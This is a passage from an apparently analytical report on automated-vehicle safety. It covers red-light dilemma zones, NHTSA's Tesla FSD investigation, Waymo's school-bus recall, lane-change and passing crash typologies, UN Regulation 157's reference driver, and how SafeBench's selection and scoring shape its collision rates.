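| 18 m/s (40 mph) | 72 m | 72 m | 4.0 s |
| 20 m/s (45 mph) | 87 m | 80 m | 4.3 s |
| 25 m/s (56 mph) | 129 m | 100 m | 5.2 s |

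A 4-second yellow is just long enough for a car travelling at 18 m/s, so on a road with that speed limit, only speeding drivers face a dilemma zone. Downhill slopes require a longer yellow, about 4.7 seconds at 20 m/s on a 3% grade.

At 15 m/s, a driver between 53 m and 60 m from the stop line can either stop or get through. If the driver in front stops and the one behind expected to follow through, a rear-end crash may result. An automated vehicle that stops whenever it can will surprise some of the drivers behind it.

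The dilemma zone also depends on how hard a vehicle can acceptably brake. The driver at 83 m could have stopped by braking at about 3.2 m/s² instead of 3. An automated vehicle that reacts in 0.3 seconds can stop from 20 m/s in about 73 m when braking at 3 m/s², so it has no dilemma zone with a 4-second yellow. A driverless shuttle with standing passengers might have to limit its braking to 2 m/s². It would then need 106 m to stop, which leaves a 26 m dilemma zone unless it approaches green lights more slowly.

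A fast reaction doesn't help if the vehicle detects the yellow late. Suppose a truck hides the signal for the first 2 seconds of yellow, and the ego vehicle is 60 m from the line and traveling at 20 m/s when the signal comes into view. If its software treats the yellow as having just begun, it will calculate that the vehicle can reach the line in 3 seconds, before the red. The vehicle will cross one second after the light turns red, though it could have stopped by braking at 3.7 m/s².

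A driver who runs a red light by a fraction of a second most endangers an oncoming driver who is turning left. Many signals show red in every direction for a second or more before the cross street gets green. A car that enters 0.15 seconds late at 20 m/s can clear a 20 m junction by 1.4 seconds after red, often before the cross traffic moves.

A left-turning car has no such protection. In the previous section's example, a stopped car needed 4.5 seconds to clear the oncoming lane. If it starts turning 1 second into the yellow, it clears the lane 5.5 seconds after the yellow began. Assuming that the paths cross 10 m beyond the late car's stop line, the late car reaches that point at about 4.7 seconds, before the turning car has cleared the lane. Crashes between two cars going straight should more often involve a driver who entered well after the light changed.

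### How an automated vehicle comes to run a red light

The simplest way to run a red light is to miss the signal. The sun may be behind it, a truck may block it, or a lamp may have failed. An automated vehicle with cameras, radar and lidar can detect a car with any of the three, but only the cameras can read the colour of a light, so the other sensors can't correct a mistake about the colour.

The vehicle may also identify the colours correctly but follow the wrong signal. A large junction can show a green arrow for the left-turn lane next to a red light for the lanes going straight. If the software assigns the arrow to the wrong lane, a vehicle waiting at the red light may set off when the arrow appears.

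Many automated vehicles use a detailed map to work out which signal belongs to which lane. When a road crew moves a signal or puts up temporary lights, the map is wrong until someone updates it. Until then, the software has to determine whether to rely on the map or the cameras.

Software trained on recordings of human driving can pick up human habits, such as rolling through right turns on red, following a queue through the end of a yellow, and starting to move when the neighbouring car does. Developers can remove obvious violations from the recordings. A habit like starting when the neighbouring car does is harder to remove, because at most junctions that car has the same green light and moving is correct.

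Human error can also cause a driverless taxi to run a red light. These taxis sometimes send remote staff a request for help with a confusing scene. Brad Templeton reported in Forbes in March 2024 that a Waymo taxi had run a red light that January because a remote worker gave it the wrong instruction. A moped rider entering the junction lost control and fell but did not hit the taxi.

The table suggests how investigators could tell these apart and how developers could test for them.

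| What goes wrong | What the vehicle's logs would show | A test that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed signal | No signal, or the wrong colour | Realistic camera images with glare and obstructions |
| Wrong signal for the lane | Correct colours, wrong assignment | Neighbouring lanes with different signals |
| Wrong map | A conflict between map and cameras | Moved, added or temporary signals |
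| Human habit | A correctly detected red light and a plan to go | A neighbouring car that starts early |
| Remote-assistance error | An instruction to proceed | Staged requests with a misleading view of the junction |
| Yellow seen late | A correct yellow and a wrong estimate of the time left | A signal hidden until partway through the yellow |

The crossing-car scenario in SafeBench would reveal none of these, because the ego vehicle is supposed to have the right to go.

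In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks for much of the evidence in the middle column. For each crash, it wants a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and includes how the system classified each signal, whether the classification was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the system planned to do. NHTSA also asks which version of the map the car had for that location.

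### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla

NHTSA opened its investigation on 7 October 2025. It covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles equipped with Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system. A human must supervise FSD at all times and remains legally responsible for obeying traffic lights.

NHTSA listed 58 incidents involving several kinds of traffic violation. They included 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. The figures for red lights alone are smaller:

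- 18 complaints and one media report alleged that a car with FSD engaged had mishandled a red light.
- Six crash reports described a car that drove into a junction against a red light and hit, or was hit by, another vehicle. People were injured in four of these crashes.

Companies filed the six reports under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires them to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Most of the other incidents involved cars that entered oncoming lanes or went straight from a turn-only lane.

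In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car appears to have stopped completely and then driven into the junction. The dilemma zone can't explain that, because the car had already stopped. A misassigned signal or a copied habit could, but NHTSA hasn't given a cause. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, so investigators thought the problem might be repeatable. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there. If the fix applied only to that junction, the problem could still occur at others with similar layouts.

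In its defence, Tesla has told regulators and courts that it repeatedly warns drivers that the system can't drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene, Newsday reported in January 2026. NHTSA is therefore examining whether drivers have enough warning and time to intervene.

When an automated car moves off from a red light, the supervising driver has little time to stop it. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to brake firmly, at 7 m/s², it stops about 3 m from where it started, probably short of the cross traffic. If the driver has relaxed because the car is standing still and takes 3 seconds, it stops after almost 12 m, well inside many junctions. An inattentive driver may therefore be partly to blame for such a crash, but the system created the danger.

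Reuters (2025) reported that Tesla didn't immediately comment when the investigation became public, and that it released a software update the same week. In one complaint, a driver in Houston wrote that the system didn't recognise traffic signals.

By 3 December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports under the Standing General Order and four media reports. Complaints had risen by 18 in two months, from 44 in October, and publicity about the investigation may account for some of the increase. Newsday compared the 62 complaints with October's 58 incidents, but the October figure also included crash and media reports. The December letter doesn't give a separate figure for red lights.

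These counts don't give a violation rate, because many owners of equipped cars may seldom use the system and others may not report violations they stopped in time. NHTSA asked Tesla for the monthly miles its cars drove with FSD engaged, which would help to estimate one. The number of red lights the cars encountered would be a better denominator, because a thousand motorway miles may not include any.

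Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), dated 15 January, extended the deadline for most of them to 23 February. Tesla had argued that it was answering three large requests at once and still had to check 8,313 records by hand, at about 300 a day. The records came from a keyword search, and Tesla said such searches returned many items unrelated to traffic violations, so 8,313 is not a count of violations.

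NHTSA granted another extension on 20 February. On 4 March, it moved the deadline for Tesla's tests and software changes to 13 April. On 20 March, it gave Tesla until 17 April to submit, in stages, the detailed accounts of each crash, which matter most for finding a cause.

At that point the case was still a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of a defect investigation. NHTSA can close a preliminary evaluation or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, which may lead to a recall. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded a Tesla investigation into how FSD performs in poor visibility. Electrek reported at the time that the investigation of traffic violations was running separately.

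Reports of similar behaviour continued with newer software. In *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, Lambert (2026) describes a Tesla that approached a railway crossing at 9 mph in August with the warning lights flashing and a train coming. The car slowed but then tried to cross, and the driver, the motoring journalist Lei Xing, braked. It was running version 14.3.7, the latest at the time. The car wasn't going too fast to stop, since at 9 mph a car can stop in about 7 m even with a 1-second reaction and gentle braking.

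The incident falls outside the definition above because a railway crossing isn't a junction with a steady red light, but NHTSA's letter includes railway crossings among the alleged defects. One incident isn't enough to estimate how often the system fails, but the dashcam video makes this one better documented than most complaints.

Liu and colleagues' track tests showed that an earlier version of FSD could brake for a car in its way. The tests are not relevant to the complaints to NHTSA, which concern whether the system obeys a signal when nothing is in its way.

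### Driverless taxis at traffic lights

There is much less public evidence about driverless taxis running ordinary red lights than about Tesla's driver assistance doing so. The taxis' better-documented problems in 2025 and 2026 occurred at junctions where the usual signals didn't apply.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut left traffic lights dark across a large part of San Francisco, and some Waymo taxis stopped and blocked streets. Waymo said that its software treats dark signals as four-way stops, and that its taxis had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the taxis sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers were delayed. Remote checks can catch software mistakes, but they can also introduce mistakes, as in January 2024, or hold up traffic when too many taxis need help at once.

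Waymo's November 2026 recall was partly about trouble at junctions where a person directs traffic by hand, which the company is fixing with a software update. Hogan notes that police officers direct traffic fairly often, for example during power cuts and large events. California's regulators had already complained about a Waymo taxi that tried to drive past a police car holding back traffic on a motorway. In both situations, the software has to put a person's directions ahead of the usual rules.

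The recall doesn't show that any taxi ran a steady red light. A count of red-light violations would miss a taxi that drives through a green light against an officer's signal, even though the taxi could cross the path of traffic the officer has just waved through.

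## Lane changes and passing

A driver who leaves a lane may be overtaking, falling asleep, joining a motorway or avoiding a parked van. Crash researchers and test designers sort these cases under names such as "lane change" and "passing", but the same name can cover different manoeuvres in different lists.

### Seven manoeuvres

| Manoeuvre | What happens | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Ego lane change | The ego vehicle moves into a neighbouring lane that runs in the same direction. | A car alongside, or a faster one coming from behind |
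| Cut-in | Another vehicle moves into the ego vehicle's lane close ahead. | The ego vehicle runs into the back of it |
| Cut-out | The car ahead leaves the ego vehicle's lane. | A stopped or slow vehicle that the car was hiding |
| Merge | A vehicle changes lanes because its own lane ends or joins another road. | A vehicle in the lane it joins, with little room left to wait for a gap |
| Drift | A vehicle leaves its lane although its driver or software did not intend it to. | Whatever is in the next lane or beside the road |
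| Passing in a same-direction lane | A vehicle changes lanes, goes past a slower one and usually moves back. | The slower vehicle, and traffic in the lane used for passing |
| Passing in the oncoming lane | A vehicle does the same, or goes round an obstruction, in the lane meant for oncoming traffic. | An oncoming vehicle |

Lane changes and passing overlap. A car that overtakes another and moves back too early cuts in on it, so the same movement is a pass for the first car and a cut-in for the second. "Passing" can also mean going past something without changing lanes, as it does in US school bus law.

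### The same names in SafeBench and in the crash typology

SafeBench's "Lane Changing" scenario tests overtaking a slow car, and Xu and colleagues use the word "overtaking" in the description. The scenario has two other cars, both ahead of the ego vehicle.

Human drivers tend to have trouble with cars beside or behind them. Three of General Motors' 44 crash stories are about ordinary lane changes. In two, the driver looks before moving over but doesn't see a vehicle in the next lane. In the third, the driver sees a car coming from behind but misjudges its distance and speed. But a vehicle with no rear sensors could pass SafeBench's lane-change test.

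In "Vehicle Passing", the ego vehicle uses the oncoming lane to get around an obstruction, but it is also supposed to avoid "driving outside the lane". Since it has to leave its own lane to pass, Xu and colleagues presumably mean that it should stay within the oncoming lane.

The 2007 crash typology divides the same manoeuvres differently.

| Manoeuvre | SafeBench category | Type in the 2007 typology if a crash follows |
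|---|---|---|
| Ego lane change | Lane Changing, but only to get past a slow car | Changing lanes, same direction, or following vehicle making a manoeuvre |
| Cut-in | None | Changing lanes, same direction |
| Cut-out | None | Probably lead vehicle stopped |
| Merge | None | Changing lanes, same direction |
| Drift | None | Drifting, same direction, or one of the types for oncoming traffic and leaving the road |
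| Passing in a same-direction lane | Lane Changing | Changing lanes, same direction |
| Passing in the oncoming lane | Vehicle Passing, if something blocks the ego vehicle's lane | Making a manoeuvre, opposite direction |

Najm and colleagues counted 338,000 lane-change crashes in 2004. A vehicle was passing another in 15% of them (about 51,000) and merging in 8% (about 27,000). Drivers changing lanes or passing were as likely to move right as left, but three quarters of merging drivers were moving left, as drivers do when they join an American motorway from the right, the usual side.

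The share of crashes counted as lane changes depends on the level of the typology. The single lane-change type accounts for 5.7% of crashes. Najm and colleagues also map their types onto an older set of broad groups, where the "lane change" group also includes drifting, parking and turning across a vehicle going the same way. That group accounts for about 706,000 crashes, or 11.9%. Nearly a third of those are turns, which most people wouldn't call lane changes.

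### Lane changes that end in a rear-end crash

A lane change can lead to a rear-end collision as well as a sideswipe. In General Motors' "Lane Change, Rear", a driver pulls out in front of a faster car, whose driver brakes hard but still hits the first car. A third car then hits the second, leaving damage that looks the same as in any other rear-end pile-up.

The government's older list of 65 scenarios put such crashes in the rear-end group, under "lead vehicle changing lanes". The merged typology puts the General Motors story under lane changes. If the driver changing lanes hits the car ahead, however, the crash goes under "following vehicle making a manoeuvre", in the rear-end group. That type had 85,000 crashes in 2004, and in 22% of them the following driver was turning right, so up to about 67,000 may have involved a lane change or a pass. Adding all of these to the lane-change type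 would raise its share from 5.7% to 6.8%.

Cut-outs are harder to categorise. One General Motors story, "Avoidance, Rear", includes a case in which the middle of three cars in a lane pulls out at the last moment and the rear car hits the front one. Najm and colleagues assign the whole story to "following vehicle making a manoeuvre", but in a cut-out the following driver has only gone straight on after the car ahead pulled out. A coder working from the police report would probably choose "lead vehicle stopped", which would not show that a third car had blocked the view.

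In a cut-out, following distance can determine whether the ego vehicle stops in time. Suppose the ego vehicle and the car ahead are travelling at 25 m/s (56 mph), and the car ahead swerves out 30 m before a stationary vehicle. If the ego vehicle takes 0.75 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s², it needs about 71 m to stop. If it was following 2 seconds behind, it has about 85 m, counting the length of the car that pulled out. If it was following 1 second behind, it has 60 m and hits the stationary vehicle at about 11 m/s.

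When the ego vehicle changes lanes, the car behind may have to brake. If the ego vehicle moves over at 20 m/s in front of a car doing 30 m/s, and that car's driver takes 1 second to react, the driver needs a gap of about 27 m to avoid a collision by braking gently at 3 m/s², or about 18 m by braking hard at 6 m/s². With a gap of 20 m, the cars avoid a collision only because the other driver brakes hard. A test that counts only collisions would not penalize the ego vehicle for that lane change.

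### When braking can't prevent a collision after a cut-in

In a cut-in, the other driver chooses the gap. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s and a car moves in ahead of it at 20 m/s, the ego vehicle only has to slow to 20 m/s before it reaches the other car's bumper. The calculation therefore uses the closing speed of 5 m/s.

If the ego vehicle is closing at 5 m/s and takes 0.75 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by 5 × 0.75 = 3.75 m before the vehicle begins to brake. Braking at 6 m/s² then takes another 5² / (2 × 6), or about 2.08 m, to eliminate the closing speed. Braking therefore can't prevent a collision if the initial gap is less than the total of about 5.8 m.

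This assumes a dry, level road and another car that keeps its speed. It also assumes that the ego vehicle begins to react when the gap is measured, brakes fully as soon as the reaction time ends, and doesn't steer away. With a gap of 5 m, the ego vehicle would hit the other car at a closing speed of about 3 m/s, so the impact itself would be mild.

The necessary gap depends most on the assumption about the other car's speed. If that car brakes at 6 m/s² as soon as it has moved over, both vehicles may stop, and the necessary gap rises from 5.8 m to about 37.5 m. Rao and colleagues based their lane-change sample on an NHTSA test of this harder case. However, a car that cuts in 5 m ahead while travelling faster than the ego vehicle poses no immediate danger, so a definition of a dangerous cut-in needs to include the speeds as well as the gap.

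### The reference driver in UN Regulation 157

Some cut-ins leave so little room that no driver could avoid a crash, so a regulator can't simply require a system to avoid every crash. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, instead compares the system with a simulated human driver that its guidance describes as competent and careful. The system has to avoid any collision this reference driver would avoid. When the reference driver would crash, a collision doesn't in itself count as a failure, but the system still has to reduce the impact.

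Cars wander a little within their lanes, so the reference driver ignores another car until its centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking builds over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

In the example, the gap would shrink by 5.75 m during the first 1.15 seconds and by about another 3 m during braking. The reference driver therefore needs a gap of about 8.8 m when the other car has moved 0.375 m off centre, before it reaches the lane line. If the other car is 1.8 m wide, in a 3.5 m lane, and moves sideways at 1 m/s, it crosses the line about half a second later, when the gap has shrunk to 6.4 m. At 0.5 m/s, a gap of only 4 m at the line would be enough, because the reference driver has had longer to react. The guidance therefore treats sideways speed as one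 of the parameters of a cut-in, along with the gap and both vehicles' speeds.

The regulation's original text also contains a simpler rule. The system has to avoid the collision if the time to collision is more than the closing speed divided by 12 m/s², plus 0.35 seconds. Like the calculation above, this assumes braking at 6 m/s², but it allows a shorter reaction time because the rule applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The table compares the two.

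| Closing speed | Gap needed with a 0.75 s reaction | Gap above which the rule requires the system to avoid a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 5.8 m | 3.8 m |
| 10 m/s | 15.8 m | 11.8 m |
| 15 m/s | 30.0 m | 24.0 m |
| 20 m/s | 48.3 m | 40.3 m |

A reference driver gives manufacturers and regulators a threshold they can calculate in advance, and it prevents a system from failing a test that nobody could pass. (ISO 34502 also uses a competent and careful driver.) But "unavoidable" then means only that the reference driver could not avoid the collision. An automated vehicle that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs only about 3.3 m to avoid a collision at a closing speed of 5 m/s, so it could prevent some collisions that the guidance classifies as unavoidable.

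The reference driver also reacts only when the other car moves. A good human driver may notice earlier that a car stuck behind a truck is signaling, and ease off the accelerator before it pulls out. A system that never does this could meet the standard and still have more close calls than a cautious person. To check for this, a test would have to start several seconds before the cut-in and let the ego vehicle set its own speed and distance.

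### How much clear road a pass needs

When the ego vehicle uses the oncoming lane, it must leave that lane before an oncoming car arrives. Suppose it travels at 8 m/s (18 mph) and spends 6 seconds in the oncoming lane to pass a parked van, while oncoming traffic travels at 14 m/s (31 mph). In those 6 seconds, the ego vehicle covers 48 m and an oncoming car covers 84 m, so the ego vehicle needs 132 m of clear view when it pulls out.

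That figure has no margin, because the oncoming car arrives just as the ego vehicle leaves the lane. The table shows how quickly the distance grows. In the standing start, the ego vehicle starts from rest behind the van and accelerates at 2 m/s² to 8 m/s. In the last row, a car at 25 m/s overtakes a 15 m truck travelling at 20 m/s on a country road, leaving a 20 m gap behind the truck before passing and ahead of it afterward. Oncoming traffic is also travelling at 25 m/s.

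| Case | Time in the oncoming lane | Clear view needed |
|---|---|---|
| Going round the van | 6 s | 132 m |
| The same, with a 2-second margin | 6 s | 176 m |
| The same, with oncoming traffic at 20 m/s | 6 s | 168 m |
| The same, from a standing start | 8 s | 160 m |
| Overtaking a truck on a country road | 12 s | 600 m |

The van can block this view, so the ego vehicle may have to edge out to see past it. A bend or a hill can also hide the road, however good the sensors are. If the software requires 132 m of visible road before passing, the vehicle may wait behind a delivery van until the driver comes back, which is safe but blocks the street.

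At low speeds, the ego vehicle and an oncoming driver can usually still avoid a crash if they see each other late and both brake. In the example with the van, they need only about 37 m between them to stop, assuming the automated vehicle reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², and the human driver reacts in 1 second and brakes at 6 m/s². On the country road they would need about 129 m, and a driver who is halfway past a truck may have nowhere to go even after stopping.

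SafeBench's passing category, which had the highest collision rate of the eight, resembles the van case. The typical passing crash in the US records is closer to the truck case. Najm and colleagues describe it as a vehicle passing another in a rural area, away from junctions, where the speed limit is at least 55 mph. Getting around a parked van in a city is little evidence that a vehicle can overtake on such a road, though a robotaxi that stays on city streets may never need to.

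### Rare crashes that do more harm

In 2004, police recorded far fewer crashes during opposite-direction manoeuvres than during lane changes, but the opposite-direction crashes were much more severe. The table also includes the two crash types in which a vehicle drifted. "Badly hurt" covers injuries the researchers classed as serious or worse, including death.

| Type in the 2007 typology | Crashes | Share of all crashes | Share of functional years lost | People involved who were badly hurt | Years lost per 1,000 crashes |
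|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes, same direction | 338,000 | 5.7% | 2.6% | 0.42% | 210 |
| Drifting, same direction | 98,000 | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.58% | 380 |
| Making a manoeuvre, opposite direction | 15,000 | 0.26% | 1.1% | 3.16% | 2,100 |
| Not making a manoeuvre, opposite direction | 124,000 | 2.1% | 7.4% | 2.58% | 1,700 |

Lane-change crashes were about 22 times as common as crashes during an opposite-direction manoeuvre, but each of the rarer crashes led to about ten times as many lost functional years. The published injury rates imply around 600 deaths in the lane-change crashes and 500 in the rarer ones, although the second figure is uncertain because there were so few of those crashes.

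The difference is mostly due to closing speed. Two cars in neighbouring lanes may differ in speed by 5 m/s, while two cars meeting head-on, each travelling at 25 m/s, close at 50 m/s. Passing in the oncoming lane also has the least connection to the General Motors list, since none of the 44 stories matches this crash type.

The last row suggests that tests of passing would miss most of the danger from oncoming traffic. Only about 11% of the opposite-direction crashes began with a manoeuvre. In the rest, a vehicle typically drifted across the centre line, and 42% of those crashes happened on bends. To cover them, a designer needs one test in which an oncoming car strays into the ego vehicle's lane and others that check whether the ego vehicle keeps to its own side.

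### Automated vehicles on the wrong side of the road

Vehicles under automated control have also crossed the centre line when they weren't overtaking. NHTSA's investigation of traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self-Driving covers cars that entered oncoming lanes during or after a turn and cars that crossed double yellow lines while going straight. In June 2024, police in Phoenix stopped a driverless Waymo taxi that had been driving in the oncoming lane near roadworks. Waymo blamed inconsistent construction signs.

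Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 332 vehicles in December 2025 because their software could make them cross the centre line at or near junctions or stop in front of oncoming traffic.

Most of these events would look like drifting in a crash table, but that term implies the path was unintended. A human driver who crosses the line on a bend may be asleep or drunk. An automated vehicle may cross because it steers badly, because its software misidentifies the oncoming lane as its own, or because its planning software briefly routes it into that lane. Engineers can use the vehicle's logs to distinguish these causes. If the planned path stays on the correct side but the vehicle does not follow it, the fault is in the steering or in the vehicle's estimate of its position. If the planned path crosses the line, engineers have to check the map, the lane detection and the rules for choosing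 a route round an obstacle.

Benchmarks may give little weight to wandering into the oncoming lane when nobody is coming. SafeBench groups "lane invasions" with harsh acceleration as matters of etiquette, and each one lowers the overall score by only about 0.001 out of 1. That penalty is sensible when a wheel touches a lane line on an empty road, but it is no larger when the car wanders into the oncoming lane. It is also the same whether the car had to cross the line to get round a parked van or crossed it for no reason.

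### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

The best-documented passing failure of driverless taxis in 2025 and 2026 involved school buses. Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be about to cross the road. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of a Waymo taxi that had driven around the front of a stopped bus, near students on the bus's right side, and then past the stop arm on its left, with no safety operator on board. Waymo's vehicles were covering about two million miles a week at the time, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

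More cases soon came from Texas. In an email to Waymo on 24 November, NHTSA cited a letter from the Austin school district listing 19 incidents (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district had asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus pickup and drop-off times. Waymo declined, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. The company acknowledged that, because of a software fault, its taxis slowed down or stopped for buses but then drove on when they shouldn't have.

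Michigan Public (2025) reported in early December that Waymo planned a voluntary recall. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025), a copy of the official entry. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* explains that the fault affected software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release. Waymo had updated every vehicle by 17 November, according to TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The repair therefore came before the formal notice, as it did in Cruise's left-turn recall.

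After the update, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A recall query reviews whether an earlier recall worked, and Chen's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) describes this one as a test of the 2025 recall. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports from the agency's filing that NHTSA had found "a large number of reported incidents", and that a majority of those it identified in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA replaced that investigation with the query, which will also look for the cause of the later incidents.

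The incidents after the update show that it didn't solve the whole problem, either because it was incomplete or because another fault has the same effect. Although they are the majority, they don't show that the update made the taxis worse. The recalled software was in use for about 13 weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and almost a year passed between then and the query, so even a lower weekly rate could have produced more incidents after the update. Schools and bus drivers may also have reported more of them once the problem was in the news.

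Waymo responds that it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny. That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and pursues it, and most school buses don't run for much of the summer. Outsiders would learn more from knowing how many stopped school buses the taxis met and how many they passed illegally, before and after each software release.

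### Whether passing a school bus belongs under "passing"

There is some reason to put these incidents in a passing category, because the taxi leaves its path to get round a stopped bus blocking a lane and may enter the oncoming lane to do so. The calculation for the parked van applies to that part of the manoeuvre.

The hazard given in the recall entry is a crash with a pedestrian, not with the oncoming car. Suppose a taxi drives past a bus at 8 m/s, 1.5 m from its side, and a child runs out from behind the bus at 3 m/s. The child reaches the taxi's path in half a second. The taxi covers 4 m in that time and needs about 7 m to stop, even with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. If the taxi is between 4 m and 7 m from the child's path when the child appears, it can't stop before it reaches the child. This is much closer to SafeBench's "Straight Obstacle", where something hides a pedestrian, than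 to "Vehicle Passing".

In a passing test, the ego vehicle succeeds by finding a safe way round an obstruction, but with a school bus it must wait, even if the road looks clear. Waymo described taxis that slowed or stopped and then drove on. That is consistent with software that eventually treated the bus as an ordinary obstruction, though the company's statement doesn't establish this. If a developer classified these incidents as passing and trained the software to get round stationary vehicles more smoothly, the violations could become more frequent.

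A taxi can also break the law without overtaking. On many roads, oncoming drivers must stop for the bus too, so even continuing straight ahead would be illegal. The taxi in NHTSA's first case did not overtake either, but crossed in front of the bus and drove down its far side.

The US crash typology has no category for an illegal pass in which nobody is hit. If a taxi hit a child, it would count as a pedestrian crash, "with prior manoeuvre" if the taxi was passing the bus and "without" if it was driving straight on from the other direction. The list of competencies that Rao and colleagues used fits better because it has an entry for school buses. Failing to stop for a school bus is most similar to disobeying a red light or a police officer's hand signal, since in each case the vehicle has to recognise an instruction to stop and keep obeying it when the way ahead is clear.

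## What a high collision rate in a test category shows

When Xu and colleagues tested a simulated driver on SafeBench's passing scenarios, it crashed in about 90% of them. Collisions with oncoming traffic during a manoeuvre such as passing made up only 0.26% of crashes in the 2004 records. Both figures can be right because a benchmark collision rate is the share of staged situations that end in a crash, while crash records also reflect how seldom people pass in the oncoming lane and how carefully most of them choose when to do it.

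### How SafeBench arrived at its rates

Xu and colleagues drew up ten routes for each of their eight categories, varying the number of lanes, the road signs and the surroundings. They used four programs to make each route dangerous. Learning to Collide, which Ding and colleagues had designed for a single cyclist scenario, sets where the other road users start. AdvSim alters other vehicles' paths. The CARLA Scenario Generator tries a grid of settings under fixed rules, and Adversarial Trajectory Optimization searches for harmful paths within set limits.

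A program that searches for collisions needs a driver to test, so the researchers trained a stand-in on ordinary simulated traffic. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties. The stand-in received only four pieces of information: its distance from the next point on the route, its forward speed, its rate of turn and whether a vehicle was in front. The table shows how often it crashed.

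| Category | Learning to Collide | AdvSim | CARLA generator | Trajectory optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight Obstacle | 32% | 57% | 61% | 68% |
| Turning Obstacle | 14% | 35% | 63% | 31% |
| Lane Changing | 56% | 65% | 32% | 70% |
| Vehicle Passing | 92% | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Red-light Running | 41% | 60% | 77% | 100% |
| Unprotected Left-turn | 63% | 82% | 76% | 85% |
| Right-turn | 46% | 52% | 67% | 50% |
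| Crossing Negotiation | 47% | 55% | 71% | 90% |

The order of the categories by collision rate depends on the program. Red-light running ranks sixth with Learning to Collide and first with trajectory optimization for the same driver.

Passing is the exception, with a collision rate of at least 90% for all four search programs. Because their results are so similar, the difficulty probably doesn't come from the search. The stand-in may have been unable to pass safely, since it had no information about the speed or distance of an oncoming car.

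### What selection does to a rate

Xu and colleagues then ran all 3,140 scenarios with four drivers, each trained with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm (DDPG, SAC, TD3 and PPO) and limited to the same four inputs. They kept the 2,352 scenarios in which at least two drivers crashed. This saves computing time and removes scenarios that lead to a crash only because of one driver's quirk.

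Keeping only the scenarios in which at least two of the four drivers crashed also guarantees a high collision rate. If the same drivers repeat those scenarios in the same way, their average rate can't be below 50%. The published average was 75%, with individual rates ranging from 60% for PPO to 83% for SAC. At most one driver crashed in each of the 788 discarded scenarios, so the average over all 3,140 scenarios must have been between 56% and 62%.

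The effect can be much larger within a category. Learning to Collide produced 100 scenarios in which a turning car meets a cyclist or pedestrian, and the stand-in crashed in 14 of them. Selection kept 13 scenarios, and the stand-in crashed in 12 of those, so its collision rate rose from 14% to 92% without any change to the software.

Selection also shows how much the results depend on the driver. The stand-in crashed in only 32% of the CARLA generator's lane-change scenarios. Yet all 90 of them passed selection, which means at least two of the four other drivers crashed in each. One of those four had the same algorithm and inputs as the stand-in and differed only in the random numbers used in training.

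### What the overall score hides

Each driver also received an overall score between 0 and 1. In the ordinary version of each scenario, the simulator's autopilot drove the other vehicles. When the generated scenarios made that traffic dangerous, SAC's score fell from 0.833 to 0.497, TD3's from 0.830 to 0.518, PPO's from 0.819 to 0.622 and DDPG's from 0.603 to 0.498, which confirms that the generated scenarios were harder.

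The score is a weighted sum of ten measures. The collision rate has a weight of 0.495. Running red lights, running stop signs and driving off the road each have a weight of 0.099. Following the route, completing it and finishing quickly each have a weight of 0.05, and three measures of smooth driving each have a weight of 0.02.

A driver that crashed in every run but did everything else perfectly would score about 0.5 overall, slightly more than SAC scored in the dangerous scenarios. Running five red lights lowers the overall score as much as one collision, and a scrape counts the same as a fatal impact. PPO had the best overall score of the four drivers in the dangerous scenarios, although it ran the most red lights. DDPG ran the fewest, perhaps because it covered less than half of its route on average and so met fewer of them.

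A car that never moved would score about 0.90 if nothing hit it, because it would get full marks for safety, staying on the route and smoothness. None of the four drivers scored that high, even in ordinary traffic. Bench2Drive, the benchmark of 44 short scenarios, has a similar flaw in its separate comfort measure. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that across eight driving models, this measure had a correlation of 0.97 with how long the vehicle stood still.

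### Why the rates rank neither dangers nor current systems

The number of crashes a situation causes is the number of times drivers meet it multiplied by the chance of a crash each time. Suppose a car meets one situation every 10 km and crashes once in 100,000 encounters. It meets a second situation every 10,000 km and crashes once in 200 encounters. Over a million kilometres, the first situation causes one crash on average and the second causes half a crash, although the second situation's collision rate is 500 times as high.

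SafeBench measures only the chance of a crash, and only in versions of the situation that a program made as dangerous as it could. Passing makes up 17% of its tests because the researchers gave each category about the same number of scenarios and almost all the passing ones remained after selection. That share does not depend on how often drivers pass on real roads.

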